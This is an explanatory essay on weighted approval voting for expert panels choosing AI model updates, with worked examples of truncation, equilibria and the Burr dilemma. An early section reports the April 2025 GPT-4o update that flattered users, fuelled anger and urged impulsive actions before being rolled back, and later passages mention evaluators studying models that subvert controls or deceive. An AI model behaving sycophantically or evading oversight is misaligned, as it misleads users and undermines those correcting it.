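# Weighted approval voting by expert panels for choosing AI model updates: how far strategic voting distorts the choice

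## How an expert panel could choose a model update

Weighted approval voting is a way for a group to choose one option out of several when some members know more than others. Each voter approves as many options as she likes, her approvals are weighted by her expertise, and the option with the largest total wins. To choose a model update, a panel of experts would vote on new versions of an AI model that the public already uses, and the developer would release the winner. The rule is easy to run, but an expert who cares which version wins, or who earns money from the result, may have reason to approve versions other than those she believes are good. Voting theorists disagree about how badly this distorts the choice, and much of their theory assumes that voters are unpaid and that their votes keep the same weight from one round to the next.

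### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A *candidate update* is a new version of a deployed AI model that could replace the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company built, reviewed, launched and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, engineers took a base model, trained it on examples of ideal answers, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers also tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one updated model.

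This process yields more possible updates than anyone could ship. The April 2025 update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Including or leaving out each of three changes gives seven possible updates, not counting the unchanged model, and varying the strength of each reward signal gives many more. The combinations are also worth comparing. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have tipped the model into sycophancy, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of their interests. Training also produces intermediate versions, which can be saved as checkpoints. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

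Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests that could block a release, and an A/B test that tracked the ratings and habits of a small number of users trying the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model to look for problems that the tests might miss. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch.

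The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post about the same events.

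OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each release, and to block releases on qualitative evidence even where A/B tests look good. The episode is only weak evidence for giving the testers votes, because OpenAI did not report how many testers had doubts or how strongly they held them. The doubters may have been a minority who would have lost any vote. The account does establish that the company heard its experts and then made the decision itself, with no rule that fixed in advance how much their opinion counted.

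### What outside experts can do

Those testers worked for OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, outside experts gained closer access to the leading developers through arrangements in which they investigate and publish their findings. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its internal systems.

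The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. According to conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

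Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the closest any of the four comes to the people with authority over the company, though Transluce gives them only a report.

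In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A voting panel would have the same problem, since experts can judge a candidate update only on what the developer lets them see.

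Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the team has six members, that they have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories.

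*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under earlier, tighter terms, relied only on the company's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

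None of this amounts to a vote, and neither Transluce's terms nor OpenAI's account of how it reviews updates mentions one. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about how it builds and deploys models, but that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". A panel that chooses updates by weighted approval is therefore hypothetical at OpenAI and Anthropic, though other developers may work differently. Apollo Research, itself an assessor, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if its findings carry little weight in actual decisions. A vote would address this worry by giving expert opinion a definite weight.

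### The rule and a small count

Under *weighted approval voting*, each expert can approve any number of candidate updates, and the update whose approvers have the largest total weight wins. An expert's *weight* is how much each of her approvals counts, and it should reflect her expertise.

The closest formal model comes from blockchain governance. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no owner in charge, so its users must agree among themselves on software changes. Disagreements have split currencies in two, as with Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. In *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) proposed that experts cast weighted votes on the updates and that the system pay them according to how the winning update turns out. Applying their model to AI updates extends it to a new setting. In both settings, few people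 can judge an update well and a bad one can do great harm. But an AI developer has managers who could overrule a panel, and the success of an AI update may be harder to record than that of a blockchain update. Payment would also break with current practice. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, Transluce is taking none for its pilot, and Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate.

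In the model of Amanatidis and colleagues, every update is either good or bad, and each expert has her own estimate of the probability that it is good. The *approval bar*, written T, is the probability that an update must reach in an expert's own view before she honestly approves it. Her *honest vote* is to approve exactly the updates that clear the bar in her own view. Take three experts, three candidate updates and a bar of 70%:

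| Expert | Weight | Chance A is good | Chance B is good | Chance C is good | Honest vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 90% | 75% | 40% | A and B |
| Marek | 4 | 50% | 80% | 60% | B |
| Ruth | 3 | 60% | 30% | 90% | C |

Update A gets 5, from Ines. Update B gets 5 + 4 = 9, and C gets 3, from Ruth, so B wins. An update with fewer approvers can win if their weights are high enough. For example, if Ruth's weight were 10, C would beat B by 10 to 9 with only her approval.

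### When a ballot departs from belief

Suppose nobody pays these experts and each wants the update she thinks is most likely to be good. Ines prefers A to B. If she withholds her approval from B, the totals become 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and A wins. Withholding approval from an acceptable update so that a preferred one wins is called *truncation*. It is one form of *strategic approval*, which means departing from one's honest vote on an update to change the winner or one's own reward.

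Ines can do this because she is a *pivotal expert*, one whose ballot can change which update wins. Ruth is not pivotal, because B has 9 without her and she could raise A to at most 8. Marek could change the winner but doesn't want to, because B is his favourite.

Experts who care only about the result have no reason to vote strategically when the panel is considering a single update. If the update is released whenever its approvers hold more than half of the total weight, voting against her own preference can never get an expert a result she prefers. OpenAI faced a yes-or-no choice of this kind in April 2025. An expert can have a reason to truncate her ballot only when she would accept at least two of the updates, because only then can her approval of one defeat the other.

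Ines's ballot approving A alone is strategic, but voting theorists would still call it sincere. A *sincere ballot* never approves one update while leaving out another that the expert prefers. Ines ranks A above B and B above C, so she can sincerely approve A alone, A and B, or all three, but not B alone. An expert may therefore have several sincere ballots but only one honest vote for a given bar, so a theorem about sincere voting does not guarantee honest voting.

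Theorists predict the outcome of strategic voting by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of ballots from which no expert gains by changing only their own. The three honest ballots are not an equilibrium, because Ines gains by dropping her approval of B, which makes A win. Marek thinks C is more likely to be good than A, so he can then approve C along with B. That raises C's total to 7 and makes it the winner. Ines likes this result least, so she restores her approval of B. The totals are now 9 for B, 7 for C and 5 for A, and no expert can gain by changing only their own ballot. B wins, as it did under honest voting, although Marek is approving an update that he thinks falls short of the bar.

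It is also an equilibrium for all three experts to approve only C, because no one of them can change the winner alone. C then wins, although two of the three think it falls short of the bar. Ines and Marek's ballots are insincere, since each prefers B to C but approves only C. Amanatidis and colleagues note that researchers studying approval voting commonly restrict the ballots that voters may cast, for instance to sincere ones, which leaves fewer equilibria to consider.

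The basic rule leaves out the option of keeping the current model, since the update with the largest total wins however small that total is. Amanatidis and colleagues define voting mechanisms so that the result can be no update, but the approval rule they study takes the highest total. A developer could add "keep the current model" to the ballot, or require the winner to have more than half of the total weight. In the example, B meets that requirement with 9 out of 12. If Ines drops B, however, A leads with only 5 and the current model stays. If she prefers B to the current model, she now loses by truncating, and the three honest votes become an equilibrium. The requirement would not deter an expert who held more than half of the weight herself, because her approval alone would meet it.

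People disagree about how far such examples apply to real panels. Some think strategic approval is mostly harmless, because an update that wins through it still has wide support. Others think it is damaging, because a few withheld approvals can defeat the update that the panel as a whole thinks best. It may even be useful when the experts share an aim and differ only in what they know. A developer might also reduce it by paying experts according to how the chosen update performs. The disagreement depends largely on whether the experts are paid, whether their weights change with their track record, and whether anyone can measure how an update turned out.

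## The case that strategic approval does little harm

Brams and Fishburn (1978) gave the classic defence of approval voting in *Approval Voting*. They compared it with every other rule under which voters mark names without ranking them, including the usual one vote each, and concluded that it gives voters the least reason to misrepresent their preferences. A famous theorem holds that nearly every rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards misreporting. Endriss (2007) pointed out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the theorem assumes each voter has only one sincere ballot. Under approval voting a voter may have several, so defenders ask how far her best ballot differs from her real opinion and whether this changes the winner for the worse.

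### Experts who only want a good update

An expert has *two-grade preferences*, which voting theorists call dichotomous, if she sorts the candidate updates into good and bad and is indifferent within each group. Brams and Fishburn proved that approving exactly the good options is a dominant strategy for such a voter, meaning that no other ballot gives her a better result, however the others vote. They weighted all voters equally, but the result also holds on a weighted panel.

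Suppose an expert has weight w, and let f(x) be the total weight that the other experts give to update x. If she approves exactly the good updates, each good update g gets f(g) + w and each bad update b gets f(b). If a good update wins, she already has the best result she can get. If a bad update b wins, then f(b) is at least f(g) + w for every good update g. Changing her ballot cannot lower b's total, because all of it comes from other experts, and cannot raise any good update's total, because she has already given each one her full weight. So b still beats every good update, and a bad update still wins.

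This still holds when there are ties if the panel breaks them by an order fixed in advance, because b still wins any tie-break against g that it won before. If the panel uses a fair draw instead, changing her ballot can't improve the odds that the draw picks a good update.

The proof works for any weight, and the expert doesn't need to know anything about the other ballots. It also covers collusion if the colluders don't pay each other. A pact that benefits every member would have to replace an update they all think bad with one they all think good. When they vote honestly, they already give all their weight to the update they think good and none to the one they think bad, so changing their ballots can't bring about that replacement.

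In the earlier example, Ines gained by dropping update B because she gave A a 90% chance of being good and B only 75%. If she cared only whether the winner cleared the 70% bar, she would be equally happy with either and have no reason to drop B. This requires her own line between good and bad to match the panel's approval bar. An expert who privately insists on 80% would approve only A. That would be her dominant ballot but not her honest vote, because B clears the panel's bar.

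If every expert has two-grade preferences that match the bar, the winner is the update with the most *honest support*, the total weight of the experts who believe it clears the bar. No rival could beat it in a weighted head-to-head vote, because experts who rate two updates the same add equal weight to both totals, and the gap comes entirely from experts who prefer one to the other. If the winner would beat every rival head to head, it is called a *Condorcet winner*. Brams and Fishburn showed that when all voters have two-grade preferences, approval voting is the only rule without rankings that is sure to choose an option no rival can beat. Honest support measures the panel's opinion, though, and the whole panel may be wrong about an update.

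The yes-or-no vote on a single update is a special case of the two-grade result. The only outcomes are releasing the update and keeping the current model, so any expert who isn't indifferent has two-grade preferences. Her best ballot is therefore a vote for the outcome she prefers, whatever the weights and whatever share of the total the developer requires. This assumes her preference is fixed, which may not be true if her colleagues have private information that would change her mind. She might also vote against an update that meets the standard for release because she expects a better one next month. Her vote would then match her preference for waiting while misrepresenting her opinion of the update.

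### Experts who rank the updates

Many experts will like some good updates more than others. Brams and Fishburn showed that such an expert should still always approve her favourite and never approve her least favourite. Giving her weight to her favourite can change the winner only to her favourite, and withholding it from her least favourite can change the winner only if that update would otherwise have won.

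With three updates, an expert who ranks A above B above C therefore need only consider approving A alone or approving both A and B. Both ballots are sincere, so her only possible strategy is truncation, which here means leaving B off. By contrast, when each voter has only one vote, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do best to vote for her second choice instead.

With four updates, an insincere ballot can be best. Suppose an expert ranks the updates A, B, C, D. In an example from Brams and Fishburn, the other voters form two camps, one approving A and B and the other approving C and D. She doesn't know which camp has more weight, but expects the gap to exceed her own weight. If the first camp has more, A and B are tied without her, and she can make A win by approving it but not B. If the second has more, she can make C win by approving it but not D. Approving A and C but not B works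 in both cases, and no sincere ballot does. Real updates could divide a panel this way, for instance if A and B share a training change that some experts distrust. The number of possible insincere ballots grows quickly with the number of updates. Three optional changes can produce seven updates, and an expert who follows the advice to approve her favourite and not her least favourite then has 32 possible ballots, of which only six are sincere.

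An expert who knows how everyone else will vote never needs to approve one update while skipping another she prefers. The proof is short when the panel breaks ties by a fixed order. Let X be the update she likes best among those that some ballot of hers could make win, and suppose she approves X and everything she prefers to X. The updates she likes less than X then have only the other experts' approvals. X has her full weight as well, so it beats them all, because otherwise no ballot of hers could have made it win. The winner must therefore be X or something she prefers to X. Since no ballot of hers could make anything she prefers to X win, the winner is X.

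When ties are broken by a random draw, a voter must also decide how a draw among several updates compares with a certain winner. Endriss (2013), in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, proved that when all votes have equal weight, she still has a sincere best reply if the draw is fair and she maximises her expected payoff. This also holds if she judges a draw only by its best and worst members, or only by its middle. Without one of these conditions, the result can fail once there are four candidates. In his counterexample, the voter's first to fourth choices have 9, 10, 9 and 10 approvals from the others. She can force a four-way tie only by approving her first and third choices, and without such a condition she may prefer that tie to any other result she can bring about.

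Sincere truncation can still change the winner, and weights make it more powerful. Brams and Fishburn wrote that if a candidate approved by a sincere voter wins, no other sensible ballot from that voter would have elected a candidate they prefer. This is nearly right when every ballot has a weight of 1, because withdrawing approval from an outright winner can at most create a tie with a preferred candidate. But with a weight of 5, Ines can make A win outright by withdrawing her approval of B.

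The two-grade proof also limits what she can gain. If a bad update wins when she votes honestly, she could not have made a good one win by voting differently. Strategy can therefore at best replace the winner with another update of the same grade, so her gain is at most the largest gap between two updates of the same grade. For Ines this is the 15 percentage points between A and B. For Marek, who thinks A and C both fall short, it is the 10 points between them. An expert who sees little difference among the acceptable updates, and little among the unacceptable ones, has little to gain, and even a mild preference for honesty would outweigh that gain.

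This is probably the best reason to think that strategic approval will be rare on a panel whose members broadly agree on what is acceptable and care little about the rest. But it doesn't limit the harm to everyone else when a member does vote strategically. Ines's strategic vote gains her 15 points by her own estimate, and the winner becomes an update that Marek and Ruth, who hold 7 of the 12 units of weight, both consider unacceptable.

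### Laslier's leader rule

Voters rarely know exactly how others will vote, but they may know who is ahead. Laslier (2009), in *The Leader Rule*, described how a strategic voter should use this information in a large election. She needs to identify the leader, the option most likely to win, and the challenger, the option most likely to come second. She then fills in her ballot as follows:

1. Approve every option she prefers to the leader.
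2. Approve the leader only if she prefers it to the challenger.
3. Approve nothing she likes less than the leader.

The ballot is always sincere, because she draws her line either just above or just below the leader.

The proof in Laslier (2006), *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, starts from the fact that a ballot matters only when the top options are within one vote of each other. Laslier assumes each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, a close race between the leader and the challenger becomes far more likely than any other, so the voter decides between those two first. If any other option is in a close race, it is most likely against the leader, so she compares that option with the leader. Close races among three or more options become rare enough to ignore.

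Suppose a developer lets thousands of outside reviewers vote on three updates, A, B and C, gives every reviewer's vote equal weight, and polls the reviewers repeatedly before the final vote. At first the reviewers expect A to win and C to come second, because those two have the most first choices.

| Share of reviewers | Ranking | Ballot if A leads C | Ballot if A leads B | Ballot if B leads A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
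| 40% | A, B, C | A | A | A |
| 35% | C, B, A | C and B | C and B | C and B |
| 25% | B, A, C | B and A | B | B |
| **Approvals** | | A 65%, B 60%, C 35% | B 60%, A 40%, C 35% | B 60%, A 40%, C 35% |

The first poll shows that B is the main challenger. The reviewers who like B best had approved A as protection against C, and they now stop approving A. B takes the lead, and no reviewer has a reason to change their vote again. B is also the Condorcet winner, since it would beat A by 60% to 40% and C by 65% to 35%.

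Laslier proved that this follows from the rule if everyone uses it, the result matches their expectations and there are no ties. Each voter approves exactly one of the leader and the challenger, so less than half of the voters approve the challenger, and fewer still approve any other option. Each rival's approvals come from exactly those voters who prefer it to the leader, so no rival has a majority against the leader, and the leader is a Condorcet winner. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, reached a related result for large elections with three candidates, where approval voting always has at least one equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner.

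Roderick Kiewiet's estimates for the 1968 US presidential election, reported by Brams and Fishburn, suggest that strategic voting would not have changed the winner. Kiewiet used survey ratings to estimate whom voters would have approved. On one set of assumptions, Richard Nixon would have had 69.8% approval, Hubert Humphrey 60.8% and George Wallace 21.3%. When Kiewiet assumed that voters would approve only one of the two front runners, Nixon still won, by 53.4% to 46.6%, but his approval fell by 16 points. If a developer required two-thirds approval before releasing an update, a drop like this would block it.

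### A panel of ten

The leader rule is much less reliable on a small panel. Suppose an expert's nine colleagues, all with equal weights, intend to give three updates 6, 5 and 4 approvals, and each approval has a 5% chance of being lost. Under Laslier's assumptions about errors, all three updates finish within one approval of the top about 21% of the time. Only the leader and the third update finish that close about 0.4% of the time, because the second update would have to lose at least two approvals. The three-way races that Laslier could ignore in a large electorate are thus about fifty times as common here as the two-way race that the rule uses to determine whether the expert should approve the third update.

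A vote is also unlikely to be lost when there are only ten ballots to count. The expert is mainly uncertain about what her colleagues think, and their opinions of different updates will often change together. For example, if they learn that a training change is harmful, every update containing it loses support. According to *The strategic sincerity of Approval voting* (2014), this kind of correlation can give voters a reason to skip a candidate, as in the example of the two camps. Weights add another difficulty, because the most likely upset may depend on one undecided, heavily weighted expert rather than on which update is second in the count.

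The rule also needs the right front runner to emerge, which may not happen even with many voters. *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a 2026 blog post, contains an example by Rob LeGrand with 100 voters and four candidates, in which candidate B is the Condorcet winner. If the voters start with D as leader and B as challenger and keep applying the rule, the lead passes from D to A to C and back to D. B gets 56, 52 and then 51 approvals, and comes second every time.

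Laslier himself helped to show that strategic voting can defeat a majority-preferred candidate when there are very few voters. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting*, considered three voters and four candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, worth 10 to her, and values the other two voters' favourites at 1 and 0. All three have the same second choice, worth 3, which would beat each of the other candidates head to head by two votes to one. But when the voters repeatedly rule out ballots that can never serve them better than some other ballot, each ends up approving only her favourite, so the shared second choice gets no votes.

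The voters are acting sensibly, because a fair draw among the three favourites is worth (10 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 3.7, to each of them. A developer might see it differently if the voters were experts who all thought the shared second choice was good enough to approve. Honest votes would then have approved it unanimously, but strategic voting replaces it with a draw among updates that each have one supporter.

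### Two grades or more

The two-grade result is therefore the defenders' best argument for a real panel, since it needs neither a large electorate nor a known leader. It does require experts to be indifferent among all the updates they think good, and among all those they think bad. This might be roughly true if the panel checked updates against a pass-or-fail list of safety requirements and no expert minded which passing update won. But Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string*, considers two-grade preferences unrealistic in many settings, and choosing among model updates is probably one of them.

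In the blockchain model of Amanatidis and colleagues, experts have to vote before they know which updates are good. An expert who only wants a good update to win will prefer one with a 90% chance of being good to one with a 75% chance, so she has as many levels of preference as she has different estimates.

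## The case that strategic approval distorts the choice

An expert with more than two levels of preference has to consider how her colleagues will vote, and redesigning the ballot cannot remove this need. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973 for every procedure that turns ballots of any kind into a single outcome without using chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and no participant can dictate the result, some participant could have preferences for which the best ballot depends on how the others vote.

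The theorem that Endriss thought a poor fit for approval voting is narrower than Gibbard's, which doesn't depend on rankings or on what counts as a sincere ballot. Gibbard's theorem applies once three updates could win, because an approval ballot is a list of updates and the weighted count turns the lists into a winner. In the first example, for instance, Ines's best ballot changed when Marek added C to his.

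The theorem does not apply to a panel choosing between two outcomes, as in a yes-or-no vote on a single update, or to a panel where one expert has more than half of the total weight and can make any update win by approving it alone. The two-grade result is also consistent with the theorem, because it excludes the preferences that give experts a reason to vote strategically. But Gibbard proved only that opportunities for strategic voting exist, and other work is needed to show how often they arise and how much harm they do.

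### Where to stop approving

Under approval voting, a voter often has several sincere ballots, which defenders count in its favour. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, argued that this "almost begs voters to behave strategically". A voter's ranking doesn't settle which sincere ballot to cast, so she has good reason to look at how the others are voting. Niemi called it contrived and unlikely to assume that voters sort candidates into only two grades, and showed that without this assumption strategic voters may fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Under a certain condition they might always elect it, but then some must at times approve candidates they disapprove of.

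An approval bar partly answers Niemi's objection, because it leaves each expert only one honest ballot. But nobody else can see an expert's estimates. If the bar is 70%, an expert who withholds approval from an update she privately rates at 75% casts the same vote on it as a colleague who rates it at 65%.

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, showed how much the result can depend on how far down their rankings voters approve. In their example, fifteen voters choose among three candidates. Six rank them A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. C would win head-to-head against A by 9 to 6 and against B by 10 to 5. If everyone approves only their first choice, A wins with 6 votes, although nine voters rank A last. If two of the four C supporters also approve B, B wins with 7. If instead three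 of the other voters also approve C, C wins with 7. The voters' rankings are the same in all three counts, and every ballot is sincere.

With three or more candidates, there are provably some electorates whose sincere approval ballots can produce every possible order of finish, depending on how many candidates each voter approves. The proof starts from an electorate with equal numbers of voters for each ranking, in which all the candidates tie. Small changes in how many candidates voters approve can then break the tie to give any order. The same can happen when there is a Condorcet winner, and the examples still hold if the electorate changes slightly.

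These outcomes may still be unlikely. If each of the fifteen voters tosses a coin to decide whether to approve a second choice, C wins outright about 85% of the time, B about 6%, and A almost never; the rest are ties. Saari and Van Newenhizen acknowledged that finding the most likely outcomes would require a model of how voters choose their ballots.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that the indeterminacy is a virtue, because voters with the same ranking may differ in how strongly they feel, and approval voting lets the result reflect that. The two critics answered that most combinations of preferences are indeterminate, so minor changes of mind could swing the result.

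For a panel with a bar, Brams and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as the experts vote honestly. The four C supporters should approve B if they think it has an 80% chance of being good, but not if they think it has a 30% chance. Their ranking is the same in both cases, so a count that ignored the difference would lose information. But a strategic expert can also move her approval line to wherever it helps her favourite.

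Brams and colleagues added that the method Saari and Van Newenhizen preferred, the Borda count, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters. Under it, voters rank the candidates, and each place is worth one point more than the place below. The evidence conflicts. In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari measured how easily small groups can manipulate each rule and found that, with three candidates, the Borda count was the least susceptible and approval voting did poorly. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* reprints the abstract of a simulation study in which Borda and approval voting were both among the most vulnerable rules, and the least vulnerable was Hare, or instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. Approval voting looks worse in these two studies than in Brams and Fishburn's original comparison, which left out rules that use rankings.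 Still, a rule can give voters many chances to manipulate the result without each one doing much damage.

### An update that all three experts approve

A small example illustrates the damage strategic approval can do. Suppose a panel of three experts values three candidate updates on a scale from 0 to 1, with an approval threshold of 0.6. If an expert only wants a good update, the value she gives each one is her estimate of the chance that it is good.

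| Expert | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Honest vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | A and B |
| Expert 2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | A and B |
| Expert 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | B and C |

All three honestly approve B, which wins with the full weight of the panel. The result changes as they truncate their ballots:

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
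|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote honestly | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | B |
| Expert 1 drops B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |
| Expert 2 then drops A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | B |
| All three approve only their favourite | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |

When expert 1 drops B, she gains 0.2 by her own valuation, while expert 2 loses 0.4 and expert 3 loses 0.6. The average value of the winner, weighted by expertise, falls from about 0.85 to 0.64. A developer could not see this loss in the published count and would probably take A's support from three-quarters of the weight for broad agreement.

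Expert 2 can make B win again by dropping A, and then no expert can gain by changing her ballot alone. This fits the defenders' view that strategic votes tend to cancel out, but it depends on expert 3 continuing to approve B, her second choice. If all three approve only their favourites, A wins with 0.40 even though everyone thinks B is good enough. Expert 3 would regret leaving B off her ballot, because her approval would have made B win.

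The experts can also get stuck with A. Suppose expert 1 approves only A, expert 3 approves only C, and expert 2 votes honestly, so that A has 0.75 and B has 0.35. If only expert 2 changes their ballot and drops A, A still wins with 0.40. If only expert 3 changes theirs and adds B, B still loses with 0.60. Experts 2 and 3 both prefer B to A, but they would have to change their ballots together to elect it. This is therefore also an equilibrium, and every ballot in it is sincere.

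Requiring the winner to have more than half of the total weight deterred Ines in the earlier example, but it doesn't deter expert 1, because A has 0.75 after her manoeuvre. If all three experts approve only their favourites, the requirement blocks A, and the developer keeps the current model even though the whole panel approves of an update. Voting in stages, for instance by drawing up a shortlist first, wouldn't necessarily help either. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found that some features of multistage procedures encourage voters to depart from purely sincere strategies, and occasionally to cast insincere ballots.

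Expert 2 can respond only if she anticipates the move. In a single secret vote, the advantage goes to the expert who best guesses how the others will vote, who may not be the one who knows most about the updates. In *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections*, the American campaign group FairVote similarly argues that strategic voters in public elections will always gain a significant advantage over less informed ones. "Always" is too strong, since expert 1 gains nothing if expert 2 is equally alert. But experts who talk to each other often, or who work in the same laboratory, would probably guess better than outsiders.

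### The Burr dilemma

Truncation can also lead a panel to choose an update that most of its members think is bad. Jack Nagel described how in *The Burr Dilemma in Approval Voting* (2007), which Smith and Smith quote at length on a website that promotes a rival method, range voting. Two candidates appeal to the same group of voters. If the whole group approves both, the two can at best tie, so each has a reason to ask some supporters to approve only him. If both succeed, a third candidate from outside the group may beat them. Retaliation makes this more likely, and if it goes far enough, every voter in the group approves only one candidate, as in plurality voting.

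Nagel named the dilemma after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the US presidential election of 1800. Each elector then had two equal votes, which Nagel regards as a variant of approval voting. Smith and Smith accept the argument but object to the example, because Jefferson and Burr finished ahead of everyone else and were not defeated by a retaliatory spiral. They think Portugal's 1986 presidential election would have been a more plausible example if it had used approval ballots.

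The three experts can face the same problem if expert 3 has more weight. Suppose the weights are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37, and expert 3 approves only C, which the other two value at 0.

| | Expert 2 approves A and B | Expert 2 approves only B |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 approves A and B** | A and B tie at 0.63 | B wins with 0.63 |
| **Expert 1 approves only A** | A wins with 0.63 | C wins with 0.37 |

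This is a game of Chicken. Each expert does best by holding out while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Suppose a fair draw breaks ties, and each expert holds out just often enough that the other can't gain by changing how often she does. With the values in the earlier table, expert 1 then holds out a quarter of the time and expert 2 a ninth of the time, so C wins about once in 36 votes. Two experts who understand their position will seldom elect C, because each would lose far more from a bad update than she could gain by holding out.

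The risk grows if the experts misjudge each other or want to punish an earlier slight. The teams that build the updates might also campaign for votes. If the same experts liked versions from two teams at a developer, each team would have reason to ask those experts to approve only its version. Experts who meet for every release could learn to take turns, or they could carry grudges from one vote to the next.

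### What people do with approval ballots

Experiments suggest that people often truncate their ballots, and not very skilfully. In *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019) gave 129 students four hypothetical elections with five candidates each and, depending on the group, two or three winners. The students saw what each candidate was worth to them and how many votes each already had, then cast the last ballot. Only 12.4% of ballots approved every candidate with a positive value, the study's definition of a truthful vote, and only 24.2% earned the most possible. More often, students approved just their best one or few candidates and ignored the vote totals. In one two-winner election, the most popular ballot approved only the top candidate and earned 0.25, while approving the top two would have earned 0.35.

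Those students had no money at stake. Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, paid 104 people recruited online $1 each, plus a bonus of up to $8 that depended on who won. All of them voted in single-winner elections, and in some rounds up to three other votes were still to come. In these elections, 33.6% of ballots were truthful, 50.6% approved only the best one or few of the candidates with a positive value, and 25.6% maximised expected earnings. The categories overlap because a truthful ballot is sometimes the most profitable one.

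Only about 15% of single-winner ballots were truthful when one candidate was worth one cent, compared with about half when a candidate worth nothing was leading. The one-cent result probably overstates strategic voting, since voters who skipped that candidate may have thought one cent wasn't worth a click. On an expert panel, the closest equivalent would be an update that barely meets the standard for approval.

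These findings make B's recovery in the panel of three look more fragile. B recovers only if expert 2 works out the right response and expert 3 keeps approving her second choice, but many participants approved their top one or two candidates more or less out of habit. If all three experts approved only their top candidate, A would win. The participants, however, were new to the task and saw exact values on a screen. Experts would know the subject better but would have to guess the quality of the updates and their colleagues' votes.

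Approval voting can still do better than plurality voting, where each voter picks one candidate, when voters are strategic. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013) ran a laboratory experiment in which imperfect information split a majority between two candidates, while a minority backed a third. They found strong evidence of strategic voting, but approval voting still produced better results than plurality voting. Their theory attributes the advantage to voters who approve both of the majority's candidates.

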